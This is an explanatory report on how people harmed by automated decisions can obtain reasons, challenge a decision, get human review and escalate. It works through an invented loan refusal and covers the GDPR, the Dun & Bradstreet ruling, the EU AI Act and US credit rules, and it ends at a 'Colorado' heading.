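# Contesting harms caused by AI: explanations, challenges, human review and escalation

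## From an AI decision to a remedy: the people and the steps

Contestability is the ability of people affected by an AI system to dispute what it did and have it reviewed and corrected. They may need this when software helps decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a welfare payment, or when a chatbot spreads a falsehood about them. European law has recognised a version of the idea since 2018, in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. When a machine alone makes a decision that seriously affects someone, that person has a right to obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision. However, *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) points out that the GDPR sets no exact procedure for this and does not specify whether the software or the organisation using it must supply the justification.

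### A refused loan

In this invented example, a lender uses a model to estimate each applicant's chance of repaying and approves a loan when the estimate exceeds 0.80. One applicant earns 2,500 euros a month and has two missed payments on file, one of which belongs to someone else. She scores 0.74, so the lender refuses her.

A lender cannot observe who will repay, so it infers this from recorded facts and picks a threshold that sets how much risk of error it will accept. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) conclude in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that some people who would have repaid will therefore be refused, even when the lender has the right data and a good model. The applicant's complaint is that the lender applied its own rule to a wrong record, which is easier to prove than an error of that kind. She does not have to argue that 0.80 is too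 strict or show that she would certainly have repaid. Whether her score clears 0.80 without the stranger's missed payment depends on how heavily the model weighs such entries.

### Contestability and recourse

The applicant could also leave the refusal alone and ask what would get her a loan next time. This is called recourse, and it means seeking a better decision in future while accepting that the present one was correct. A lender might advise her to earn more, or to go a year without missing a payment. That would be poor advice for this applicant, since she would be making up for a debt that was never hers.

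Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, add that recourse and contestation put people in different relationships. In recourse, the applicant and the lender cooperate, and neither questions the model's output. They become adversaries when the applicant contests the decision. She suspects an error, and the lender may face liability or lose trust if she finds one, so it has some incentive to hide errors. She also has to find the error herself, although developers and lenders are responsible for showing that the model is reliable in general.

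Huang and Grote separate evidence that is enough to start a review from evidence that is enough to reverse the decision, and they define contestability by the first, lower standard. A letter from the creditor showing that the missed payment was someone else's should be enough to start a review. To get the refusal reversed, she would also need a corrected score above 0.80 or another reason that the lender accepts.

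Researchers disagree about how much the word should cover. Huang and Grote define it narrowly, as information that one person can use to demand that one decision be revoked. For simplicity, they assume that no human took part in the decision. Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, define it more broadly, to include influence over a system's future decisions and the use of complaints to find its blind spots. They also use "recourse" to mean disputing an outcome, which is nearly the opposite of its meaning here. The narrow definition better describes what the applicant needs this month, but it leaves out how the wrong entry got into her file, which matters to every other applicant with the same problem.

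### Explanation and justification

An explanation shows the applicant how the decision was made, while a justification gives reasons why it was right. Dignum and colleagues illustrate the difference with a lender that refuses a loan after taking the applicant's age into account. Citing age explains the refusal but does not justify it under anti-discrimination law. The lender would have to connect age to an acceptable policy, such as requiring that borrowers be legal adults and that the loan end before they retire.

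In the invented case, "two missed payments and a modest income" accurately explains the refusal but doesn't justify it, because one of the missed payments is not hers. Dignum and colleagues say a person can challenge the input, the algorithm or the output. The input is the obvious one to challenge here. She could also argue that the model weights missed payments too heavily, or that the refusal is wrong for reasons the model doesn't account for, but both would be harder to establish from outside.

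Huang and Grote use "justification" for the separate question of whether a lender should use the model at all. Answering it requires statistics on the model's whole track record, which experts have to produce and an ordinary applicant could hardly check.

### The people in a dispute

| Role | In the loan case | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Affected person | The applicant | Supply facts that the lender lacks, and start a challenge |
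| Representative | A lawyer or debt adviser; in a workplace dispute, often a union | Frame the argument, and bring similar cases together |
| Front-line worker | The employee who answers the applicant's call | Pass on reasons and documents, usually without power to change the result |
| Reviewer | A senior credit officer | Reconsider the refusal and reverse it |
| Deployer | The lender | Set the threshold, keep the records and answer for the decision |
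| Provider | The company that built the scoring model | Change the model |
| Auditor | An internal or outside examiner | Test the system across many applicants |
| Regulator | A public authority | Investigate the organisations and enforce the law |

One organisation can hold several of these roles. A bank that builds its own model, for example, is both provider and deployer. Some disputes also involve a party that isn't in the table. If the wrong entry came from a credit bureau, neither the lender nor the model's developer can correct the original record. The names for these roles also vary. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems, usually calls the regulator a "market surveillance authority", which the European Commission's *Article 3* definitions page describes as a national authority. Dignum and colleagues use "representatives" for the people who answer for the algorithm, whereas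 here a representative acts for the affected person.

The front-line worker and the reviewer are easy to confuse because both discuss the case with the applicant, but they differ in whether they can change the decision. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the field, stresses that a human at the end of the process may be no safeguard if that person lacks the authority to decide otherwise or sees only what the system supplied. A reviewer who only rereads the applicant's file, with both missed payments still in it, would probably refuse her again.

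### The route in eight steps

1. **Notice the harm.** The applicant must know that a decision went against her and, ideally, that software played a part. A refused loan is hard to miss. A false statement in a chatbot's answer to a stranger is not.
2. **Learn the reasons.** The lender tells her that missed payments and income counted against her.
3. **Ask.** She wants to know which payments, on what dates and owed to whom. Only at this point does the error come to light.
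4. **Challenge.** She asks the lender to reconsider, says which entry is wrong and attaches proof.
5. **Get a review.** The credit officer checks the entry, corrects the file and scores the application again.
6. **Escalate.** If the lender refuses or never replies, she takes the case to someone more senior, then to an outside dispute body, a regulator or a court.
7. **Obtain a remedy.** She gets a new decision on the right data, a corrected record and perhaps compensation.
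8. **Correct the system.** The lender finds out how a stranger's missed payment reached her file, and whether the same fault affected others.

In real cases, people skip some steps and return to others. An applicant who gets no reasons for a decision may have to escalate before she can prepare a challenge, and one who wins at the review doesn't need to escalate.

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, identifies five points where the route from decision to remedy can fail. The person may get no reasons, or get reasons without the evidence to check them. She may have evidence but nowhere to take it. An appeal may exist with no criteria for success, so reviewers decide as they please. Or she may win and see nothing change, as when a credit bureau admits an error but does not correct the record. Stewart argues that research and regulation have concentrated on the first problem, the lack of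 reasons. Telling the applicant that she scored 0.74 explains why the lender refused her, but she still cannot check the figure.

Stewart also examined 168 legal cases from 2012 to 2025, of which 120 had ended. Claimants with at least partial access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 finished cases, and those with none succeeded in 1 of 11. Success meant a judgment or injunction, a regulator's finding against the defendant, or a settlement of at least $50,000. This large gap is weak evidence that access causes success. Stewart says the gap is almost certainly due to selection, since most disputes never reach a court. In addition, a single researcher coded all the cases. In borderline cases, the researcher counted claimants as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, which is close to measuring whether they had a good case to begin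 with.

In six cases against online platforms, the claimants had full access but still lost because Section 230, a US statute, shields platforms from liability for much of what their users post.

### Herrera and colleagues' loop

*Co-Explainers* (Herrera, García and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shorter cycle: explain, feedback, update, govern. The system first produces an explanation, such as a list of the factors that mattered or a statement of what would have changed the result. The affected person then questions it or lodges a structured objection. In the third stage, the system presents more evidence, records the objection, preserves the original output and, where appropriate, sends the case to a human. The last stage uses audits, performance dashboards and explanations tailored to each role to oversee a model that outsiders cannot inspect.

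The third stage includes a sensible precaution against chatbots' tendency to agree with users. Herrera and colleagues want an objection to change the explanation and the handling of the case, but not to push the system toward the user's preferred conclusion. If the applicant writes that the missed payment is not hers, the system should show the entry and its origin and pass the matter to the credit officer, rather than simply take her word and raise the score.

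Of the eight steps, the loop covers the middle ones in most detail, where the applicant learns the reasons, asks and challenges. It begins after she has noticed the harm. Redress is among its aims, but none of its four stages obliges anyone to decide her case or correct her record, so a lender could complete the whole cycle, log everything and still leave the refusal in place. Herrera and colleagues present the loop in a position paper without an experiment, and leave it to later work to test whether it helps anyone.

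### Alfrink and colleagues' framework

Alfrink and colleagues start earlier, with the design of the system. They reviewed papers published between 2016 and 2021 and drew from them five features that a contestable system should have:

- Built-in safeguards limit what the system can do alone. A second system outside the organisation might check each decision, for example, and send disagreements to a human.
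- Interactive controls let staff, and sometimes affected people, correct a decision or add context to it.
- Explanations cover the organisation's rules as well as the model's, and include a justification. They depend on a log of the inputs, the decision rules and the state of the model at the time.
- Channels for requesting human review lead to someone who can change the decision, and are open to third parties acting for individuals or groups.
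- Tools for scrutiny, mostly documentation, let outsiders examine the system as a whole.

The six practices cover what the organisation does throughout the system's life. Before building the system, developers assess the harm it is likely to cause and make contestability a condition for accepting it. They let affected people argue with them over the choice of data and model, which the literature calls an "agonistic" approach. During development, they test for bias and collect feedback. After launch, they monitor results and use appeals to identify faults. They teach the people who work with the system about its limits. They also submit to outside oversight, if necessary by a trusted intermediary who can see confidential material.

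The list rests on the view that contesting is an exchange of arguments between the affected person and those in control, so a form that collects complaints and returns a standard reply would not qualify. Alfrink and colleagues call the framework preliminary. It collects scholars' recommendations, and they left others to test it in particular settings. Moreira and colleagues have since devised a score from 0 to 1 that rates a system on eight properties, including traceability, independent auditing and ease of contesting. The score relies mainly on a self-assessment questionnaire, so a lender would be grading its own system.

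### When the AI Act's rules apply

Apart from its bans, the AI Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk AI systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the start of these duties for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the affected uses.

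| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models; governance and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining rules |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI systems for non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for Annex III high-risk systems |
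| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026.

The high-risk rules apply to a system already in service when they start only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but private lenders have no such deadline. If the invented lender introduced its scoring model in 2026 and has not significantly changed the design since, the high-risk rules might not apply when it refuses an applicant in 2029. The applicant would then have to rely on the GDPR and consumer credit law.

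## What each person in a dispute needs to be told

After the lender refuses the loan, it has everything that went into the decision, including the credit file, the model version and the score of 0.74. Sending all of it to everyone in the dispute would help few of them. The applicant would have to search technical records for one wrong entry, and a regulator would learn little about the lender's general conduct from one person's file.

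Herrera and colleagues say the recipient's role should affect what the lender reveals, in what form, and what the recipient can do next. They argue that this is about more than readability because each role carries different obligations. One document can't be easy to read, detailed enough to audit and usable as evidence of compliance all at once. The best test of an explanation artefact (any record or text that explains a system or a decision) is probably what the recipient can do next.

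### The applicant

The applicant needs the reasons, the facts behind them and a way to object. A letter that named the two missed payments would have saved her from having to ask which they were:

> We have refused your application of 3 March. Our scoring model put your chance of repaying at 0.74, and we lend above 0.80. Your income of €2,500 a month and two missed payments on your credit file lowered the score most. The missed payments were €45 to a phone company, due on 12 May, and €310 to a furniture shop, due on 9 September. If either entry is wrong, you can send us proof by 2 April, and a credit officer who can change the decision will look at your application again. Someone else can write to us on your behalf.

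She can act on this at once, because she knows whether she ever owed money to that shop.

Herrera and colleagues sketch a loan case in which an applicant is told that her credit score is below the threshold of 650. The system suggests changes, such as earning more or reducing debt, and lets her submit new documents or explain unusual circumstances. However, an applicant whose record contains an error can't tell from the score and threshold alone that she should submit documents, and the suggested changes offer only recourse, a way to qualify by changing her finances.

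### What people asked for in the Delft study

For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (2025), Yurrita, Verma and colleagues interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to visitors, mostly in the Netherlands and Spain. The interviews were about a system that Amsterdam proposed in 2019 but had not put into use by January 2024. When someone reported an address, a model would estimate the probability of illegal holiday letting, and civil servants would decide whether to investigate.

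Each interviewee read a short news item about the system and then a mock letter warning them that the city had found their home to be an illegal holiday let. The letter mentioned a penalty of up to €21,750 and gave them six weeks to object by phone. Finally, they read an information sheet about the system's purpose, data and model. It listed the factors that had raised their risk score, such as the street code (+3.87), whether the report was anonymous (+2.5) and the floor area (+0.63).

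All 21 people first wanted to know why the system had flagged them, and the list of factors did not satisfy them. One said, "Tell me the things I have actually missed." A factor such as a street code with a weight of +3.87 does not give a landlord a specific claim to confirm or deny.

The other information they wanted depended on how much they knew about AI. The researchers recruited seven people with low AI literacy, seven with medium and seven with high. Those with low literacy were mostly not interested in how the system worked, because they did not see how they would use this in an objection. People with medium literacy wanted to know about the data so that they could ask about bias and privacy. The people interested in using the model and its development as grounds for a challenge were mainly those who had worked on fairness in AI.

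It also depended on the situation they imagined. Someone with a permit could produce it, but someone who had never let the home would struggle to prove that. Some interviewees started to question the system itself only when they imagined the second case.

This is good evidence of what educated people ask for when they receive such a warning, since all the interviewees had at least a bachelor's degree. It is weaker evidence of what would help them win a dispute, because nobody contested a real decision. A few said they would not have read the information sheet outside an interview, although some raised concerns about the system only after reading it.

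Almost all of them wanted information that was short, simple and specific to their case. One suggested a diagram of the case with the details at the end. A lender could do something similar by combining a short letter with a longer record.

### The representative

Many interviewees wanted help from a third party with both legal and technical knowledge, who could ask questions on their behalf and might know of similar cases. The loan applicant might turn to a debt adviser.

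The adviser needs the case file, which should contain the refusal letter, the credit data, the lender's lending rules, notes of any calls, the deadlines and the applicant's signed permission. The adviser can then check the letter against the data and decide whether to dispute the entry or the weight the model gave it. Similar cases are harder to obtain because the lender can't hand over other customers' files, so the adviser would have to rely on past clients or anonymised figures.

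### The front-line worker and the reviewer

The employee who answers the applicant's call needs to know what the score means and how far to trust it. Herrera and colleagues want systems to disclose their confidence and known limits, so that people neither rely on them blindly nor dismiss them. The employee's screen might read:

> This customer scored 0.74, and we lend above 0.80. The model predicts that about 74 in 100 applicants with this score will repay, so we refuse many people who would have repaid. It treats every entry on the credit file as correct. Entries that the credit bureau matched without an address are the most likely to belong to someone else. You can read the entries to the customer and accept documents, but you cannot change the decision. Any dispute about an entry goes to the credit officer the same day.

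An employee who sees only "0.74, refused" may tell the applicant that the computer must be right.

The credit officer needs the full decision log, which records the inputs, system version, output and human actions behind one decision.

| Field | Record |
|---|---|
| Application | 3 March, 10:42; €8,000 over 36 months |
| System version | Scoring model 4.2 |
| Income | €2,500 a month, from payslips |
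| First missed payment | €45, phone company, 12 May; bureau matched name, birth date and address |
| Second missed payment | €310, furniture shop, 9 September; bureau matched name and birth date only |
| Output | 0.74 |
| Rule | Approve above 0.80 |
| Human actions before refusal | None |
| Later events | 8 March: customer disputes second payment by phone; employee passes case to credit officer |

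The incomplete match supports the applicant's claim before she has sent any proof. After confirming the error, the officer can remove the entry and rerun the same version of the model. The version number matters because the provider may have updated the model since March. If the officer used the new version, nobody could tell whether the correction or the update had changed the score.

### The auditor and the regulator

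An auditor needs to know whether the applicant's problem is a rare slip, which requires comparable records from many cases. Herrera and colleagues suggest giving auditors the origin of the data, the decision logs and checks for consistency between cases. An extract from the lender's records might look like this:

| Refusals in one quarter that involved a missed payment | Address matched | Address not matched |
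|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 1,800 | 240 |
| Applicants who disputed the entry | 54 | 36 |
| Disputes the lender upheld | 9 | 30 |

In this invented example, the figures would give the auditor good reason to test the matching rule and recommend a change, even though each complaint looked like an isolated mistake to the person handling it.

A regulator needs the lender's and provider's documents arranged by legal duty. For each duty, an index would list the document that shows compliance, the person responsible and the date of the last change. Under the duty of human oversight, for example, the regulator should find the credit officer's written authority to reverse a refusal. If it is missing, the regulator can demand an explanation or open an investigation.

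The companies under scrutiny would write this index themselves, so the regulator must also be able to examine the underlying material. The AI Act gives market surveillance authorities access to a high-risk AI system's documentation, to the data its provider used to train and test it, and, under stricter conditions, to its source code.

### Reasons for a decision and reasons for a system

Most of these records describe how the lender reached its decision, but not why it uses the model at all or why it chose 0.80. *Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025) examined this difference in interviews with 14 experts on AI regulation from European universities and public institutions. The experts sorted 40 cards, each describing a way to explain or contest a decision, and commented on a map of 648 academic papers.

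The experts also discussed a real system, which the French family benefits agency, CAF, uses to predict welfare fraud among 13 million households. It flags about 100,000 households a year for detailed investigation. The experts had to advise both the agency and a fictional claimant whom the system had flagged.

Schmude and colleagues draw on the interviews to distinguish descriptive explainability (how a system works) from normative explainability (the rules and reasons behind its decisions and its use). Normative explainability resembles justification, but also includes knowing who is in charge and whom to contact. They also distinguish individual from collective challenges, and courts from other channels such as ombudspersons.

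A claimant who disputes her own flag needs to see her own record, while a group that accuses the agency of targeting poor households needs to see patterns across many cases. The experts noted that a decision can follow every rule and still result from a bad policy, in which case the claimant would find no error in her file. One expert said that the claimant "doesn't stand a chance", because the model's indicators counted against people like her and she could hardly change them.

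Another expert warned that an agency that explained its decisions properly would receive more challenges than it could handle. That is a real problem, although some of those challenges would presumably be justified. The experts suggested involving citizens in designing such systems, so that fewer would feel the need to object later.

The study helps clarify the terms but offers little evidence about what works. It collected expert opinion within the EU, and most of the experts knew the judicial routes much better than the alternatives. Nobody measured whether claimants did better with one kind of explanation than with another.

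### From the provider to the applicant

The lender can pass on only what it has. For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires several records, which end up in different hands:

| Record | Main contents | Who gets it | How long it must last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Design choices, training data, tests and risk management | Authorities, on request | 10 years after the provider puts the system on the market |
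| Instructions for use | Purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks, suitable input data, human oversight, and how to collect and read the logs | The deployer | The provider keeps a copy in the technical documentation |
| Logs | Events that the system records automatically | The provider or deployer that controls them; authorities, on request | At least six months, unless other law provides otherwise |

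Suppose the provider found in testing that scores were less reliable when a credit bureau had matched an entry without an address. Its engineers would record this in the technical documentation, which the lender has no general right to see. The provider should also include it in the instructions for use, which must cover foreseeable risks and input data. Otherwise, the lender won't learn of the problem. The lender then has to show the warning on its employees' screens and list the entries in its letters, in addition to meeting the Act's duties to tell people about the system and explain its role on request. If anyone leaves the detail out, the applicant is again told only about "two missed payments".

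The rules on logs leave larger gaps. High-risk systems must record events automatically, but the Act sets minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. For credit scoring, it states what the logs should make possible, including monitoring and detecting risks. A provider could arguably comply with a log that doesn't show how the bureau matched an entry.

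Six months is also short. If the lender deleted its log in September and an applicant discovered the wrong entry in October, after a second lender had refused her, she could no longer reconstruct the first decision. Banks have to keep these logs with the records that financial services law requires, which may last longer, but data protection law discourages organisations from keeping personal data longer than they need it.

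None of these duties will bind lenders before December 2027. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) thinks the 2026 amendments were more cosmetic than substantive and mainly delayed the duties, so lenders will probably face much the same ones when the delay ends.

### When several companies supply the parts

In the loan case, the credit bureau knows how it matched the entries, the provider knows how heavily the model weighs them, and the lender knows why it chose 0.80. A hosting company may hold the logs. The applicant deals with only one of these companies, and that company may not be able to answer her question.

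When many organisations contribute to a result, it is unclear what a person is contesting and who has to respond. *From Stem to Stern* (Balayn, Pi and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for a research workshop, calls this the "many hands problem". It raises the question for others to work on and doesn't offer an answer.

The AI Act deals with part of this by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. Because the duty concerns the provider's own suppliers, it may not cover a bureau that sells credit files directly to the lender. To learn how the bureau matched the furniture shop's entry, the lender would need a term in its contract with the bureau.

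Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, points out that deployers take on a provider's obligations if they rebrand a system, substantially modify it or repurpose it for a high-risk use. A lender that adapted a marketing model to score loans would therefore have to produce technical documentation for a system it did not build. The original provider normally has to cooperate, but not if it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses, in which case the lender could owe the regulator documents it cannot obtain.

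One of the Delft interviewees said that if a city outsources its system, the contractor has to fix it, but the city should answer to citizens because they can't be expected to know who is responsible for the fix. The same rule would suit the lender. The applicant wouldn't have to chase suppliers, though the lender would still have to get the missing facts from them.

### When nobody can explain the model

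Even with complete records, the lender may be unable to explain why a complex model gave a particular score. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (Herrera and Calderón, 2025) proposes a framework called LoBOX for this situation. It distinguishes accidental opacity, which results from poor documentation, confusing design or institutional secrecy, from opacity that comes with the model's complexity. Francisco Herrera is also lead author on the proposal to vary explanations by role, so the two works are not independent support for that idea.

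Under LoBOX, an organisation first removes accidental opacity. It then limits where the model is used and monitors it with tools that approximate how the model reaches its results. Where people still can't understand the system, they have to rely on institutional safeguards such as audits, appeals and professionals who can override it. Complaints and audit findings can require the organisation to return to an earlier stage or redesign the model. Throughout, developers and auditors receive technical diagnostics, while affected people receive plain-language reasons and a way to appeal.

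Herrera and Calderón illustrate this with a group of banks that share a deep learning model. Similar applicants receive very different explanations, and most applicants can't understand or use them. Marginalised applicants do worse, and nobody can trace this to a single variable. In response, the regulator requires public reports on differences in approval rates, a review board across the banks, regular audits with synthetic data, and recertification before updates. Rejected applicants can take their cases to an ombudsperson.

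The invented applicant doesn't need most of this. The lender can show her the furniture shop's entry however complex its model is, and lenders and other organizations could probably show people the relevant record in many disputes about wrong facts. LoBOX is more relevant when the data are right but the applicant suspects the weighting. Public approval rates might then reveal a problem that no individual explanation would. But the ombudsperson would see the same unexplained score as the applicant, and Herrera and Calderón do not say how to decide the applicant's case without a usable explanation.

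The LoBOX paper describes its framework as a conceptual proposal and acknowledges that it would need adapting where people have little trust in institutions. It classes institutional secrecy as accidental, and so as something to reduce, but it also cites the exposure of intellectual property as a drawback of full transparency. A lender could exploit this tension by presenting a commercial secret as unavoidable opacity.

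### Who decides what each person learns

An organisation that writes a different account for each reader also decides what each reader does not find out. The lender could tell the applicant that her score was too low but not mention the doubtful match. Herrera and colleagues call this danger "impact washing", where an organisation shows people favourable explanations and hides harmful practices.

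In the Delft study, people with low AI literacy rarely asked how the system worked. Yet some interviewees noticed problems only after reading a sheet that a few said they would normally have skipped. If the lender gave people only the information they asked for, those who knew least about AI would be the least likely to discover they had grounds for a complaint.

The law can guarantee everyone involved in a dispute some minimum information, even if the lender would prefer not to share it. The applicant can already request a copy of her personal data under the GDPR. Under the AI Act, deployers will receive instructions for use and authorities will have access to documentation. But the Act doesn't give a debt adviser a separate right to the case file, nor does it give an auditor who works for rejected applicants access to the lender's logs.

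A legal minimum can also guarantee people little explanation. The experts Schmude and colleagues interviewed thought it was still unclear whether the EU, national authorities or the public institutions that use the systems should interpret the law's demands for explanation. Until someone settles this, organisations will largely interpret the minimum for themselves.

The reply is therefore only partly convincing and seems to need two additions. First, the lender should produce every version from the same decision log, so that a reviewer or auditor can compare them. Herrera and colleagues propose consistency checks of this kind, which would catch a letter that left out the second missed payment. Second, the applicant should be able to ask for more detail than the lender thinks someone in her position needs. The lender may have good reasons to refuse some requests, such as protecting other customers'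 data or stopping people from gaming the model, but neither would justify withholding the details of a missed payment it counted against her.

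## The notice and reasons owed to the person affected

An applicant who doesn't know that software scored her has little reason to ask how it did so. Laws on automated decisions therefore tend to require organisations to give general notice that they use such software, often before they decide anything, and to explain their reasons after deciding against someone. The general notice is easy to provide, but people can easily miss it. Most of the legal argument is about how much detail the explanation must contain.

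### GDPR Articles 13 to 15

Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require an organisation to give people certain information without being asked. It must do this when it collects data from them directly, for example on a loan form, and normally within a month if it gets the data elsewhere, such as from a credit bureau. If it makes serious decisions by machine alone, it must say so, give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the likely consequences. This information can only be general, because the organisation has not yet decided the person's case, and it often ends up in a privacy policy.

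Article 15 gives her the right to request a copy of her data and the same meaningful information about the logic, including after a refusal. The organisation has a month to reply, or up to three if the request is complex. In February 2025, the EU's highest court made it very hard for an organisation to argue that it owes her only the same general description because Article 15 repeats the wording of the earlier articles.

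### The Dun & Bradstreet case

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, arose after a mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had rated her as not creditworthy in an automated assessment. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain the logic behind the rating. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell her any more than it already had. Its earlier explanation included the statement that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

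In October 2019 an Austrian court found this explanation inadequate. The company provided nothing new, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the decision, concluded that the company had done enough. CK sued again, and a second court appointed an expert to work out what the company owed her. According to the expert, this included the data used, the mathematical formula, the value given to CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information.

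There was good reason to want a check, because the score the company had sent CK showed very good credit standing, yet the operator had refused her a contract costing ten euros a month.

### What counts as meaningful information

The Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used, and the company can't avoid explaining by saying its system is too complex. The Court reasoned that someone who doesn't understand the reasons for an automated decision can't properly use the right to contest it under Article 22.

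The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so handing over the algorithm, a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. The Court suggested that it could be sufficient to tell CK to what extent different data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different for the decision to change.

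The lender might tell the invented loan applicant "With one missed payment instead of two, you would have scored above 0.80" or "With an income of €2,900, you would have scored above 0.80." The first statement would lead her almost directly to the furniture shop's entry, and the second to look for a better-paid job. Both appear to fit the Court's description, and the lender would choose which one to send.

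The Court did not adopt the expert's list. It treated checking personal data for errors as a separate part of the right of access, which covers both the input data and the resulting credit profile. It also held that the company must explain any difference between the score it sent CK and the one that led to the refusal. A person can therefore check the facts about herself more easily than the calculation. That probably suits most applicants, who could do little with a formula, but an adviser with technical help might want one.

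### Trade secrets

Austrian law had generally denied people access to their data where this would reveal a trade secret. The Court of Justice ruled that a member state can't settle the question in advance. A company that believes an explanation would expose its secrets, or other people's data, must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. That body weighs the interests on each side and decides how much the person may see, but it should not withhold everything.

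This takes the final decision away from the company that benefits from secrecy, but it is slow. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in CK's favour and the Court's judgment, and the case then still had to return to Vienna. Few people would fight that long over a phone contract, so many companies that claim secrecy will presumably never have to prove that claim.

In the loan case, the lender could hardly claim that the missed payment is secret, because it is the applicant's own data. It would have a stronger argument for secrecy if she asked for the weight of every factor.

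### The AI Act and Article 86

The GDPR's duties to explain an automated decision apply when a machine alone makes it. A lender whose credit officer genuinely considers each application could argue that it owes no such explanation. The AI Act covers more of the decisions in which a human takes part.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to tell people when they use a high-risk system listed in Annex III to make decisions about them, or to help make them. The notice need not include reasons, but Article 86 lets a person ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers decisions that are based on such a system's output, that have legal or similarly serious effects, and that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Since the duty to explain falls on the deployer, a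 lender that uses such a system can't simply refer her to the company that built it.

Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. After the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, it will therefore matter most to people whose cases a human considered. Article 86 also excludes systems used in critical infrastructure, and EU or national law can make further exceptions.

It is unclear whether anyone can rely on Article 86 before December 2027. *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, identifies Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III as the part subject to the new dates for high-risk systems. The notice duty in Article 26 is in Section 3, so lenders don't have to comply with it until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, where the general starting date was 2 August 2026, so on a literal reading the right already exists.

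Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines what is high-risk, is in the postponed Section 1. A lender could therefore argue that no scoring model counts as high-risk yet. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, which lists credit scoring. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, another law firm's summary, gives December 2027 as the date for Annex III systems in general, which is closer to the lender's reading. An applicant loses nothing by citing Article 86 now, but it would be unwise to rely on it alone. If the refusal was fully automated, Article 15 of the GDPR already entitles her to an explanation.

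### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

For decades, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, a lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them within 60 days. It can't just say that she failed to meet its internal standards or to reach a qualifying score, so "You scored 0.74, and we lend above 0.80" would not be enough on its own.

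The required detail is still modest. The official commentary on Regulation B allows a lender to name a factor without saying how or why it counted against the applicant. For example, the lender can write "length of residence" even if it means that she has not lived at her address long enough. It might tell the invented applicant only of "delinquent credit obligations", with no amount, date or creditor.

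The Fair Credit Reporting Act partly makes up for this. When a credit report contributed to the refusal, the Act requires the lender to name the bureau that supplied it and to tell the applicant that she can get a free copy and dispute errors. She would have to find the furniture shop's entry herself, but she would know where to look. Together the two laws serve her fairly well, though they would do less for someone with an accurate file who suspected that the model had weighed it unfairly.

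The federal regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, applied these rules to AI in its 2022 and 2023 guidance. It told lenders that a model's complexity doesn't excuse them from giving specific reasons, and that they can't choose a reason from the government's sample form unless it is the real reason. The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025 as its priorities changed. The duty to give reasons comes from the statute and Regulation B, so a change in guidance doesn't remove it.

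### California

California regulates automated decisions through its consumer privacy law. State officials approved the regulations in September 2025, and businesses must comply with the duties on automated decisions from 1 January 2027 (California Privacy Protection Agency, *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy*, 2025).

A business must give notice at or before the time it collects the information it plans to use. The notice must explain how people can opt out, what kinds of information affect the output, and what part a human plays, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), which compares the California and Colorado rules. The final regulations dropped an earlier requirement to include the system's logic in the notice, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, but a business must still provide the logic to anyone who makes an access request. That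 person can also learn the system's output about them and how the business used it. In some cases, the business can offer an appeal to a human instead of an opt-out.

The regulations apply only when software fully or substantially replaces human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan explains that a business falls outside them if a person knows how to interpret the software's output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. Many smaller companies are exempt. The privacy law also excludes much of the data that banks and credit bureaus handle under federal law, so someone refused a loan in California may find the federal notice more useful.

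### Colorado

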